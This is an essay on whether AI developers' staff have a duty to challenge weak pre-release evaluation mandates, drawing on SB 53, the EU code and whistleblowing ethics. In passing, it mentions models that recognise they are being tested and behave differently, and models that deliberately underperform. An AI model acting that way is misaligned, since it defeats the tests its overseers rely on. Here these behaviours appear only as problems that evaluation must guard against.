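# Whether AI developers' staff have a duty to challenge weak evaluation mandates

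## What an evaluation mandate is and how staff can challenge a weak one

An evaluation mandate is a requirement that an AI developer test a model for a dangerous ability or tendency before making a certain decision, usually the decision to release it. The requirement can come from a law, the company's own published policy or an agreement with others. These tests, called evaluations, check whether a model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or escape its developer's control. Companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, run evaluations before release, some of them voluntarily.

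The science behind these tests is young. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, noted the "lack of rigorous science of AI evaluation" and warned that people may take tests run before release for assurances of safety. A mandate can therefore be weak in the sense that a company can fully comply with it and still miss the danger it was meant to detect. Employees who run the required test or depend on its result are well placed to suspect this. People disagree about what duty these employees then have. On one view, they must press for a better test even if doing so puts their careers at risk. On another, pressing for one is good but not required (philosophers call such acts supererogatory). A third view leaves the matter to the legislators, regulators and executives who have authority over the rules.

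### How an evaluation works and who handles it

To test hacking ability, for example, designers start from a harm they fear, such as an attack on a power grid, and work out which skills a model would need to cause it or help cause it. They turn those skills into scored tasks, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw, and set a threshold above which the model counts as dangerous. Testers then run the model on the tasks, giving it tools, more computing time, better prompts and sometimes extra training. Without this work, called elicitation, the model can seem less capable than it would be in the hands of a determined attacker. Finally, somebody compares the score with the threshold and decides whether to release the model, and with what safeguards.

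A mistake at any of these steps can hide a danger. The tasks may be too unlike real attacks, or the testers may have had a week when they needed a month. The model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness. All of these faults can lower a test's sensitivity, which is the share of dangerous models it flags.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of an EU code of practice that covers the most capable models, describes in detail how to divide the work of evaluating models and managing their risks. A team with both technical and subject expertise conducts the evaluations. Executives in charge of research or products are responsible for managing the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors how they do this and cannot also run research or product development. A board committee oversees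 the whole process, and internal auditors report to the board on whether it is adequate. A company that follows this scheme counts as meeting the code's requirement for clear responsibilities.

Companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do at each level of danger, are much vaguer about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%. The study found it unclear who makes the final decision or has a veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. The study covers only what companies have written down, so some may have risk officers or internal auditors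 they don't mention. Still, an employee who doubts a test can't count on finding a named person responsible for hearing the concern.

### Who writes a mandate and who can change it

Legislatures write some mandates, and changing those takes a new law. SB 53, California's 2025 statute on the most capable models, directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027, but only to the definitions that determine whom the law covers, such as "frontier model". The EU code is not a statute, so it is easier to revise, at least in principle. The experts who chaired its drafting asked the Commission to review it regularly, for example every two years, and asked the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, to issue guidance in between.

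Companies write their own safety frameworks and can rewrite them when they like. Anthropic described version 3.0 of its framework, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite, and by July 8 its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments in companies' frameworks appeared to have weakened from one version to the next without a clear justification.

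Voluntary agreements bind only the parties that join them, and a party can change one only with the others' consent. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which prompted several of the frameworks now in use. These sources also influence one another. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of that company's policy, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. In this way, rules that began as internal policy at a few companies have become part of what governments expect of all of them.

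### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main testing duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue together with that of their affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous year. The State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires them to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how they approach ten topics. Several of these topics concern testing, namely how developers set and assess thresholds for dangerous capability, choose safeguards based on the results, review those results before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and use third parties to assess the risk.

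The section does not name a test, set a minimum accuracy or fix a threshold. It also does not plainly require an outside evaluator. The developer must publish, with each new model, the "extent to which" third parties took part, but read literally, that extent could be zero. In the same publication, the developer must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its own framework, so its testing is always measured against a document it wrote itself.

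That document does bind the developer. The full act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff from the evaluation organisation METR, accordingly describe framework commitments as legally binding. But Stelling and colleagues write that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation, and that many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" at the points that matter most. The two readings are compatible, because the Attorney General can check a promise to run a named test before every release, with a stated threshold, much more easily than a promise to evaluate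 models as appropriate.

Employees who draft the testing pages of the framework, or choose the tests that go into them, therefore help write the mandate they work under, and the state can later enforce what they write. They have an incentive to write vaguely, because a precise promise exposes the company to fines that a vague one mostly avoids. But the company can replace a poor test without a vote of the California legislature. It can amend its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

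### What the EU code requires

The EU code is voluntary. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU AI Act, which is binding. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies may show compliance in other ways and gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement. Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories and say that Meta declined to sign.

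The code sets far stricter standards for the quality of testing than SB 53 does. Signatories commit to evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Results must have internal validity, meaning they are accurate within the test itself. This requires, for example, that the sample is large enough and that the model did not see the answers in training. Results must also have external validity, meaning they are a fair guide to how the model behaves outside the test, and other researchers must be able to reproduce them. Elicitation must match what the relevant attackers could manage and minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. Evaluation teams must have adequate time, and the code describes at least 20 business days as suitable in most cases. Independent outside evaluators must also take part,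 unless the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified.

The developer still chooses the evaluation method. The code lists question sets, benchmarks, attack-style testing and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task, but only as examples. The signatory also defines its own risk tiers, decides how to use them and sets a safety margin. That margin must account for how far its tests may have failed to bring out the model's full capabilities and how accurate similar assessments were in the past.

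One provision that bears directly on staff who doubt a test requires a signatory to assess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds for concern. The signatory must separately assess adherence, meaning whether it has done what the framework prescribes, and adequacy, meaning whether the framework suits the risks. SB 53 also requires a yearly review, but companies need only update the framework "as appropriate".

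### Breaking a mandate and obeying a weak one

Suppose a framework requires a hacking test on the final version of each model. A team that skips the test, runs it on an earlier version or falsifies the score has broken the mandate. That is misconduct, and in California the company can be fined for it. But a team could also test the right version and honestly report a score that is low only because the tasks don't resemble any real attack. The public may be in just as much danger, but nobody has broken a rule, so staff have no one to report.

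Complaint channels tend to cover breaches of a mandate rather than weaknesses in the mandate itself. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let staff anonymously notify a senior officer of "potential instances of noncompliance", and an update posted in March 2026 added a way to make informal inquiries about potential violations. These provisions are sensible, but an employee who thinks the required test is poor has no noncompliance to report if the company is following it fully.

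The line between a weak evaluation and an unlawful one is not always sharp. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. A company seems to comply if it honestly describes a weak test and its result, but it may break the rule if it cites a test it knows is weak to claim that its model cannot mount a cyberattack. In the EU, using a weak test can itself be a breach, because testing must be state of the art. A company that keeps using a poor test when a clearly better one exists can hardly meet that standard, though it may well comply if the poor test is the best anyone has. The same flaw can therefore be unlawful in one place and lawful in another, and an evaluator may need a lawyer to tell her which applies.

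### An invented case

In a hypothetical case that later sections return to, Ruth runs cyber evaluations at a large developer in California. The company's framework requires a particular hacking test before any release, and no release can go ahead until she signs a certificate. The certificate states that her team ran the test as the framework prescribes and that the model scored below the danger threshold. Both statements are true, but Ruth believes the test has a sensitivity of only 60%, meaning that four in ten dangerous models would pass. No rule obliges the company to use a better test.

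Ruth can sign the certificate without lying because it doesn't state that the model is safe, though readers may conclude more from it than it states. If it did call the model safe, she would have to vouch for something she doesn't believe, and ordinary honesty would settle most of the question. Her figure of six in ten is an estimate and could be wrong. How strongly a pass indicates safety also depends on how common dangerous models are, which requires a separate calculation. Ruth has an unusual amount of power because the release depends on her signature. Many other employees may doubt a test but have no such control over the release.

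### The ways to object

The mildest thing Ruth can do is comment on the problem in a meeting or in the margin of a draft. This is easy for her, but her colleagues can forget it by the following week.

A written dissent is harder to forget. She sends whoever owns the test a memo with her estimate, the evidence for it and what she would change. She may still sign the certificate and attach the memo. Executives who then go ahead do so knowing her objections. The EU code gently encourages both steps by listing "clear communication and challenge of decisions" among its examples of a healthy risk culture.

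Beyond persuasion, Ruth can file a formal report. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff responsible for handling the gravest risks an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to officers and directors. To use it, she must believe in good faith that her information indicates either a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. She has no violation to report, so she would have to argue that a test that misses four dangerous models in ten amounts to such a danger. Making that argument would not settle whether the law protects her.

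Comment, dissent and report are all forms of internal challenge, which means pressing for a mandate to be revised through people or channels inside the company. None of them stops the release, but refusing to sign does, at least until the company finds another signatory or changes the rule. Refusing also puts Ruth in open conflict with people who were counting on a launch date and increases the risk of retaliation, which means dismissal, demotion or some other harm because she raised a concern.

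If she resigns, she no longer has any part in the release, but she also gives up her access and her veto, and her successor may sign the next morning. The company learns something from her resignation only if she explains it, and the public only if she explains it publicly.

External disclosure means taking the concern to a regulator, a legislator, an outside expert or the press. It comes last because she can't take it back, and because details of what a hacking test misses could help attackers. Whistleblowing overlaps with external disclosure. It means an insider's disclosure of wrongdoing or danger to anyone able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation, so a formal report to the board can be whistleblowing but a silent resignation is not.

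The order is rough, and Ruth doesn't have to take the steps in sequence. She might lose less by sending a confidential message to the European AI Office, which has an online tool for whistleblowers, than by resigning. Kodama and Chen suggest that staff consult a lawyer before using an internal reporting channel or making a disclosure to outside authorities.

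## The case that staff must press for revision

One can think Ruth has a duty to challenge the hacking test inside her company without thinking she has a duty to disclose its weakness outside. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) divides outside reports into those made to a supervisory authority and those made to the public through the media, and notes that the public ones raise the most ethical questions. Philosophers often assume that such a report needs a justification because it breaks a confidence or a loyalty. A memo to one's own manager breaks neither, so an argument can show that Ruth must write the memo without showing that she must call a journalist.

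The arguments for a duty start from Ruth's part in the release, her position in the company, or the standards of her profession. A second invented employee, Omar, helps show how far each argument extends. He maintains the company's payment system and heard about the weak test from a friend on Ruth's team. He believes what Ruth believes but has no part in testing.

### Complicity in the release

Most philosophers who defend whistleblowing point to the harm it prevents, and Richard De George's criteria are the best-known version of this approach. In *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, Davis (1996) argued that the approach fits badly with what is known about real whistleblowers. It likens them to a passer-by who must help a stranger when helping requires little sacrifice, but many whistleblowers lose their careers. It also requires a serious harm and a fair chance of preventing it, but whistleblowers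 often speak too late to prevent the harm, and some expose deceit that injures nobody.

Davis's main example is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets for the space shuttle Challenger. Boisjoly argued against the launch in January 1986, but his managers overruled him, and all seven people on board died. He became famous as a whistleblower for testifying to the presidential commission afterwards, when it was too late to prevent the deaths.

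Davis therefore based the duty on the whistleblower's own share in a wrong. Sharing responsibility for a wrong by contributing to it is what philosophers call complicity. On his theory, a person must reveal what she knows to the public, or to someone suited to act on the public's behalf, when all of the following are true:

- She knows it because of her work for the organisation.
- She belongs to the organisation voluntarily.
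- She believes that the organisation, though legitimate, is engaged in a serious moral wrong.
- She believes that her work will contribute to the wrong, more or less directly, if she does not reveal what she knows.
- She has good grounds for these two beliefs.
- The two beliefs are true.

The list does not include lawbreaking, what Ruth might lose or the odds of success. Defenders of the older approach reply that Davis misread both it and the Challenger case. That dispute matters less for Ruth than whether she meets the conditions.

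She knows about the test through her work, and she took the job freely. It is much harder to establish whether her company is doing something seriously wrong. Suppose every existing hacking test misses about four dangerous models in ten, and the company openly admits this. Some people would still object to the release, but it is hard to accuse the company of concealment or carelessness. Now suppose a test with a sensitivity of 90% exists, and the company keeps the old one because it is cheaper. The company is then exposing people to a danger they don't know about and that it could easily reduce. If it also cites the pass as a reason to trust the model, it is misleading them. Under Davis's theory, this can count as serious wrongdoing even where the framework permits every step.

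It also matters what the executives know. An executive who has never seen Ruth's estimate is mistaken, and perhaps careless, but she isn't knowingly releasing a model on the basis of a poor test. If Ruth gives her the estimate and she dismisses it, the accusation becomes far more serious. So Ruth often can't tell whether Davis's conditions are met until she has raised the problem inside the company. Davis wrote his theory to explain disclosure, but anyone who applies it honestly to a weak test has to start with internal challenge.

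The condition about contribution is easier. The release can't go ahead without Ruth's signature, so her work contributes to it about as directly as anyone's could, even if someone else might sign if she refused. Her silence may contribute as well. Boisjoly stopped objecting the night before the launch, once his managers had plainly stopped listening. On Davis's reading, Thiokol was later trying to mislead the government about the accident, and Boisjoly's silence would have helped it. Ruth's company could likewise tell a regulator, truthfully, that its head of cyber testing signed the certificate and raised no concerns.

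If Ruth signs and attaches a memo, she still contributes to the release, though the people who order it can no longer plead ignorance. *What is complicity?* summarises a framework that Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin published in 2013, in which a person can contribute to a wrong without deserving blame for it. It makes separate allowance for people who act under coercion or who take part in a lesser evil. Ruth could fairly say that she signed under protest because staying was the best way to get the test replaced before the next release. That excuse is good for one release, maybe two, but it would be hard to believe after three years of identical memos.

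If Ruth refuses to sign, she has largely withdrawn her contribution. Suppose the company then finds another signatory and releases the model. The public is in as much danger as before, but Ruth no longer contributes to it, so Davis's argument, awkwardly, gives her little reason to go to a regulator. She would have more reason if the company kept using tests or reports she had written. Complicity therefore makes a strong case that Ruth must not sign in silence, but it supports external disclosure only when nothing she can do inside the company would end her part in a serious wrong.

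Omar doesn't meet the condition about contribution. His payment system helps the company make money, but if that were enough, the company's cooks would be complicit in the release too. In Lepora and Goodin's terms he is a non-contributor, though he might still be open to criticism for condoning what others do. Some philosophers go further and count silence as complicity when a person owed the wrongdoer a warning and withheld it. On this view, Omar is complicit only if he owed a warning. The company has plenty of people better placed to give one, but he might owe it if he learned that none of them had spoken up.

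### Accountability for how one uses an office

The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Michele Bocchiola agree with Davis that whistleblowing can be a duty, but for a different reason. *Is Whistleblowing a Duty?*, their 2019 book, argues that whistleblowing as an individual act of dissent can deserve praise but falls short of a duty. It becomes a duty when it is part of how an organisation holds itself to account. *Theories of whistleblowing*, their 2019 survey of the field, calls the picture of a lone person acting on conscience the "Extrema Ratio" view, from the Latin for a last resort. The survey contrasts this with a "Deontic" view, which treats whistleblowing as an ordinary duty of people who work in organisations, and suggests using the two together.

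*Whistleblowing, or the Resistance to Institutional Wrongdoing from Within*, by Bocchiola and Ceva, describes the ordinary duty to speak up as part of an "ethics of office" that makes officeholders responsible for scrutinising and correcting their own institution. The argument runs roughly as follows. An organisation gives people offices, meaning roles with powers granted for a purpose. Each person's work depends on others using their powers as intended, so officeholders owe one another an account of how they use them. When someone uses a power in a way that its purpose can't justify, the organisation has gone wrong from within, and it can put this right only if the people who notice speak up. They must therefore do so as part of the job, just as an accountant must query an invoice that doesn't add up.

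The company probably gave Ruth, a cyber specialist, the power to hold up a release because it wanted someone who would notice if the prescribed test was failing to detect dangerous models. Her manager might argue that the power exists to confirm that her team ran the test properly, so she uses it correctly when she signs, and the quality of the test is someone else's responsibility. But a clerk with a checklist could confirm that the test was run properly. If the company did want her expertise, Ruth can't justify signing without objection by appealing to the purpose of her role.

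This argument depends mostly on which description of the job is right, and the documents that create the job can help settle that. The EU code's yearly review covers adequacy as well as adherence, so doubts about whether a test is good enough are clearly somebody's responsibility. If a company's framework leaves such roles vague, Ruth has to rely on the evident purpose of the signature.

This argument supports a more modest duty than Davis's theory does, and one that is easier to accept. It doesn't require Ruth to show that her company has done anything seriously wrong. She owes her colleagues the information she has because they need it to do their own jobs properly. The duty is also mutual, so executives must listen to her, answer her, and make it safe for her to speak. If nobody at the company is responsible for hearing her, the company's failure comes before any failure of hers.

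The same features limit how far the argument supports raising concerns outside the company. Ruth owes her account mainly to the people she works with, so a memo followed by a real answer would normally satisfy the duty, even if the answer was no. Ceva and Mokrosinska (2020) extend duties of answerability to relations between the institutions of a well-ordered society, as well as within each one. On that view, Ruth might also owe candour to a regulator that relies on her company's results. But Ceva and her co-authors developed these ideas largely with public institutions in mind, and an AI developer is a private company. Applying them to a developer is most convincing where the state has in effect handed it a public task, such as running the tests on which public safety depends.

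*Whistleblowing and complicity in normative theorizing on political corruption*, a critical response to a related book by Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti, argues that whistleblowing should remain a last resort rather than become routine. It adds that people in a hierarchy differ in their power to resist unjust practices, and so in their responsibility for them. The first objection has some force against calls to the press but very little against memos, which organisations already expect people to write. The second seems right, and it applies to Omar, who also holds an office but has no power over testing and no expertise in it. He probably meets his obligation to his colleagues if he asks Ruth's team whether anyone has told management and, if nobody has, passes the concern on.

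### What the professional codes require

Three professional codes bear on what technical staff owe the public in this case. The 2018 code of the ACM, an international society for people who work in computing, comes closest to describing Ruth's job. It gives computing professionals a special responsibility to provide "objective, credible evaluations" to employers, users and the public. Under the code, they should take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce risks in machine learning systems, and they must report to "appropriate parties" anything that might lead to major risk. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its developers should reassess it often or not deploy it.

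The same code requires professionals to follow rules, including company policies as well as laws, unless they have a compelling ethical reason not to. But "rules that are judged unethical should be challenged", and a rule may be unethical if it "has an inadequate moral basis or causes recognizable harm". Professionals should also consider challenging a rule through existing channels before they break it.

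Ruth doesn't have to decide whether her weak mandate is unethical in this sense, because the principle on evaluation applies to her either way. The mandate requires her to run a mediocre test, which by itself hurts nobody, and it doesn't forbid her from running a better one alongside. The harm comes when executives treat a pass as sufficient grounds for release, and one could reasonably blame either the rule or the executives for that. Don Gotterbarn and Marty Wolf, who co-chaired the society's ethics committee, give an everyday example of the same problem in the booklet that contains the code. An app for reading books lets people with poor eyesight enlarge the text, as its specification requires, but the instructions for doing so are in tiny print. They call the app an ethical failure even though it meets the requirement.

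The ACM code is much more cautious about external disclosure. It says that if leaders don't act on a risk, "it may be necessary" to blow the whistle, but warns that misguided reports can also do harm. Professionals must protect confidential information unless it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself, and even then they may disclose it only to appropriate authorities. Ruth's company has broken no law or internal rule, so she would have to argue that releasing a model on the basis of such a poor test violates the code's principle on evaluation. A regulator might count as an appropriate authority, but a newspaper would not.

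The code also covers computer systems that become part of society's infrastructure. Where proper standards of care don't exist for them, computing professionals have "a duty to ensure they are developed". This is the closest the code comes to a duty to get a mandate rewritten, rather than to report a risk. The provision is in the section on leadership, but the ACM counts anyone with influence over others as a leader, so it could well cover the head of a testing team. Whether it covers Ruth also depends on whether her company's models have become infrastructure.

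Members of the IEEE, a society for electrical, electronic and computer engineers, agree under its code "to disclose promptly factors that might endanger the public or the environment". They also agree to offer honest criticism of technical work, to be realistic in claims based on data, and not to retaliate against anyone who reports a violation of the code. Ruth's memo is honest criticism of technical work, so the code clearly supports a duty to raise her concerns internally. The promise to disclose dangers could support more, because the code doesn't specify who should be told. Read literally, it could oblige an engineer to warn the public directly, but a frank conversation with the head of research could equally satisfy it. The clause is therefore weak support for anything as drastic as going to the press.

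The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) in the United States has the most definite rule for engineers who are overruled. If others overrule an engineer's judgement in circumstances that endanger life or property, she "shall notify" her employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". This goes further than the ACM's "may be necessary", because notification is compulsory and can include an outside authority. The rule applies only after she has given her judgement to someone who could overrule it, so internal challenge comes first here too.

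Two other NSPE rules help Ruth less than they seem to. One allows engineers to approve only documents that conform to applicable standards, and the other requires them to notify the proper authorities and withdraw if a client insists that they sign something that doesn't. Ruth's certificate conforms to the applicable standard, but the standard itself is flawed. A rule requiring engineers to include all relevant information in their reports helps her more, since the fact that the test misses four dangerous models in ten is surely relevant to what a pass means.

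### Lawful but inadequate standards in engineering

Engineers have faced weak standards before. NSPE's Board of Ethical Review, which dates to 1954 (NSPE 2026), applies the code to hypothetical cases. One of these, in NSPE's *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare*, closely resembles Ruth's. A developer wants to build a health care facility whose access road crosses a tidal marsh, and plans to replace a small culvert with a bridge that lets more water through. Local rules require a design that can handle a 25-year freshwater storm, on the assumption that future weather will resemble past weather. The engineer suspects that, as the sea rises, the project could make some homes upstream uninhabitable a decade or more sooner than otherwise. She proposes an expensive study of the flood risk to twenty homes. The developer tells her to go ahead without it unless a regulator asks for one.

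The board held that the engineer's duty to protect the public is "not bounded by what is required by law". She should first try to persuade the client. If that fails, she should propose describing the concern in an engineering report that regulators and the public can read. If the client refuses that too, she should withdraw. The board was slightly firmer in its formal conclusion, where it made no mention of the client's agreement and said that an engineer who is reasonably certain of harm should put the concern in the report. It also said that if she had thought serious harm unlikely, she might have been free to proceed, as long as she stated publicly in writing that confirming this would take a fuller study.

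This suggests a step for Ruth between a private memo and a leak. She could press her company to include her estimate of the test's sensitivity in the risk summary that SB 53 requires it to publish. Regulators and outside experts would then learn of the weakness from the company itself, and a single percentage would not show attackers which techniques the test misses. If the company refused, then by the board's reasoning she should withdraw. She would lose more by withdrawing than a consulting engineer, who can drop one client and keep the others. For an employee, the nearest equivalents to dropping a client are refusing to sign and resigning.

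NSPE's *Public Health and Safety* describes a case in which there is no building code. An engineer concludes from new weather data that a coastal housing development should be able to withstand a 100-year storm surge, but the developer refuses to build to that standard because of the cost. The board said the engineer should keep trying to persuade the developer and withdraw if that fails. It said she should also "consider" contacting local officials to argue for up-to-date building codes across the region. The board thus recommended campaigning for a better public rule less strongly than arguing with the client or refusing to take part.

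NSPE also describes a case in which an engineer rejected a shipment of products, his supervisor overruled him, and he took his concerns to senior management. The supervisor fired him for insubordination, and he then told a federal agency about the threat to public safety. According to NSPE material that discusses the decision, the board found him justified in going to the agency. That finding does not establish that he had a duty to go. In an older opinion, Case 82-5, which EZ-PDH's *Ethics for Professional Engineers* reprints for a training course, nobody alleged a danger to safety, and the board concluded that the engineer had a right to disclose but no duty to.

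These opinions support a firm duty to argue, to record doubts and eventually to withdraw from the work, provided that lives or property are at stake. The wording of NSPE's code supports a duty to notify an outside authority, but the board has been more reserved about it in the cases above. Because the opinions are advice from one society's committee about hypothetical cases, they don't bind Ruth, but they show how experienced engineers reason about inadequate standards.

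The codes give Omar surprisingly strong grounds to raise the problem, though he may see this as a burden. The ACM's duty to report "any signs of system risks that might result in harm" applies to all computing professionals, whatever they work on. The code also calls for a careful assessment first, and because Omar's knowledge is second-hand, that means talking to Ruth. An older engineering rule fits him even better. The canons that NSPE approved in 1946 and replaced in 1964 covered dangerous conditions on work for which an engineer was not responsible. Under the wording NSPE preserves, the engineer "will promptly call such conditions to the attention of those who are responsible". This is a reasonable duty for a bystander. Omar has to make sure that the right person knows, but he doesn't have to investigate, refuse anything or go to the press.

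### Staff who hold no licence

One objection is that these codes were never meant for people like Ruth and Omar, or at least don't bind them. NSPE's 2026 history of its code says it expresses what the profession demands of "licensed professional engineers", and most AI researchers have no engineering licence. The ACM does enforce its code, but only against members. Individuals can file complaints about members' violations, and the ACM's ethics committee adjudicates them, but it can't discipline non-members or AI companies. The ACM's president described the code as "a contract among ourselves as professionals", and people aren't normally bound by a contract they haven't made.

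The objection weakens the argument from professional obligation. Staff who aren't members of a professional society haven't promised to follow its code, so for them the code is only evidence of good practice. The ACM addresses its code to anyone who uses computing technology "in an impactful way", but a society can't bind non-members just by saying its code applies to them.

The other two arguments still hold, because they don't depend on a licence. If an electrician checking the wiring in a nursery finds a fault that the official checklist doesn't cover, he must tell someone even if his licence has lapsed, because he knows about the fault and the parents are relying on the check. Ruth is in much the same position, since her complicity depends on what her signature does and her accountability on the job she accepted.

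Ruth lacks the protection that a profession gives its members. A licensed engineer who refuses to approve a design can tell her manager that any other licensed engineer would have to refuse. Ruth can't say this, and she knows that a less worried colleague could sign instead. Refusing would therefore hurt her more than it would hurt the engineer, and achieve less. That is a good reason for AI evaluators to form a profession with its own standards. Until they do, her lack of protection may affect how much anyone can demand of her, but she still has a duty to say what she knows.

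### The problem of many hands

The other objection is that no single person is responsible for a weak test. One group at Ruth's company designed the hacking tasks, another chose the tools and prompts, and a committee set the threshold. Ruth signs the certificate, executives decide on the release, and a separate team builds the safeguards meant to catch what the test misses. If the model later helps someone shut down a hospital's computers, each of them can truthfully say that the outcome depended on the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. So many people contribute to what a government does that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result.

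Thompson preferred to judge each official by what she contributed and by how knowingly and freely she did it. He rejected placing all the responsibility on whoever is at the top, and he also rejected placing it only on the group as a whole, which in practice excuses every member. Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* similarly proposes an ethics that "reattaches individuals to their collective deeds" while allowing for differences in their choice and power.

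By Thompson's standards, Ruth is one of the more responsible people at the company. The designers may not know how many dangerous models their tasks miss, and the executives may not know the term "sensitivity". Ruth both knows about the weakness and has the power to delay the release, and she may be the only one who does. Her responsibility doesn't shrink because others share it, just as two people who push a car off a cliff can't each claim to be only half responsible for the damage.

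The objection is also more about blame after a disaster than about what to do beforehand. A court or a historian may be unable to divide the fault for an attack among forty employees, but Ruth doesn't need to solve that problem to see that the executives lack a fact she has. In a company where knowledge and authority belong to different people, the danger often goes unnoticed because everyone assumes that somebody else has mentioned it. A memo from one employee is therefore more valuable when more people are involved.

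The objection applies more strongly to Omar, and more strongly still to a duty to disclose externally. Hundreds of employees may know roughly what he knows, and it would be strange if all of them had to contact a regulator. If Ruth's team has already told the executives, Omar can reasonably leave it there. But if he finds that everyone has been relying on someone else to tell them, he should send the email himself, which would be awkward but take about ten minutes.

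## The case that career risk makes objecting a choice

Omar would face ten awkward minutes for sending his email. If Ruth takes her doubts about the hacking test to a regulator or a newspaper, she could lose her job and struggle to find another in the field. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the harsh treatment of whistleblowers, some of whom have gone to prison, as a reason to hesitate before calling disclosure obligatory. On this view, Ruth would deserve admiration for speaking out but would do nothing wrong by keeping quiet.

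### De George's five conditions

Richard De George, whose approach Davis criticised, worked out his criteria in the early 1980s with the Ford Pinto in mind. The Pinto was a small car whose fuel tank could rupture and catch fire when another car hit it from behind. De George thought people were starting to treat engineers as moral heroes, and he wanted a more realistic account of what they owe the public. Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the rule of thumb he proposed. Engineers and other employees of large corporations may go public about the safety of a product if:

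1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. Their immediate superiors have not satisfied them, and they have tried every other channel in the company, including the board.

They have a duty to go public only if two more things are true:

4. They have documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong.
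5. They have strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

This list doesn't mention what the employee might lose. Later versions of the condition about success do. Small Time Whistleblower's *A New Whistleblower Ethic (Part 1)* (2016), a blog post by someone who had reported problems at a nonprofit, summarises the 2006 edition of De George's textbook. In that summary, the employee must also have good reason to think that going public is worth the risk of retaliation. Ethics Sage's *When Should You Blow the Whistle?* (2024) gives much the same reading. But Bouville (2007), in *Whistle-blowing and morality*, complains that De George separates optional from mandatory whistleblowing without considering the employee at all. The version matters to Ruth because, if only the odds of success count, she has the same duty whether she has two years' savings or none.

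### Whether Ruth meets them

A model that can break into a hospital's computers could do serious harm. But De George was writing about products with a known defect, whereas Ruth knows of a defect in the test, and the model itself may be harmless. She can say only that there is a serious risk, because the test would pass four in ten dangerous models. That is probably enough, since no particular Pinto was certain to catch fire either.

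Ruth can tell her superiors by sending the memo. Trying every other channel would take longer. She could go to the head of research and then file a report through the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires. But directors receive only quarterly summaries of those reports, and the launch may be three weeks away. De George's wording makes no exception for urgency. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, an essay in a student philosophy journal, restates the condition more leniently, requiring employees to go only as far as is reasonable and safe for them. On that version, Ruth could stop once it was clear the company would release the model before anyone answered her.

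The condition about evidence is harder to meet. Suppose Ruth ran the hacking test on ten models that slower and more expensive tests had already shown to be dangerous, and it flagged six. She could document this, but an impartial observer might fairly reply that ten models are too few. To show that the company's policy is wrong, she would also have to show that it could have used a better test or should have waited for one. The results belong to the company, so showing them to an outsider may break her contract. Small Time Whistleblower warns that evidence is seldom as convincing as it first seems to the person who holds it, and that employers contest it with evidence of their own.

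Ruth can probably reach the point where going public is permissible if she has time, and with good records she might also meet the evidence condition. She would then have a duty to go public only if she could show that it would work.

### Why the condition about success often fails

Hardly anyone has strong evidence in advance that publicity will prevent a harm, because the result depends on what editors, officials and executives decide. Ruth's chances are worse than most. Her company has followed its framework, so California's Attorney General may have nothing to fine it for. A reporter would have to explain why a model that passed its test is a scandal. Even if the story embarrassed the company into dropping the test, a better test might take months to build, and by then thousands of customers might be using the model.

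Small Time Whistleblower describes ten issues its writer raised at a nonprofit, only two of which had led to even minor changes after more than two years. This is one person's account of one employer, but the post's broader point seems right. Journalists tend to call a whistleblower successful when she wins compensation for retaliation, and they seldom discuss whether anyone corrected the original problem.

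Under De George's condition, staff have no duty to speak out at a company that reliably ignores its critics, because they have little reason to think it will help. The awkward result is that staff owe the public less when their company is worse at listening. De George could rightly reply that nobody has a duty to make a useless sacrifice, but his wording also removes the duty in many cases where speaking out might help but staff lack strong evidence that it will. Someone who sees a swimmer in trouble should throw a rope even without strong evidence that it will reach her.

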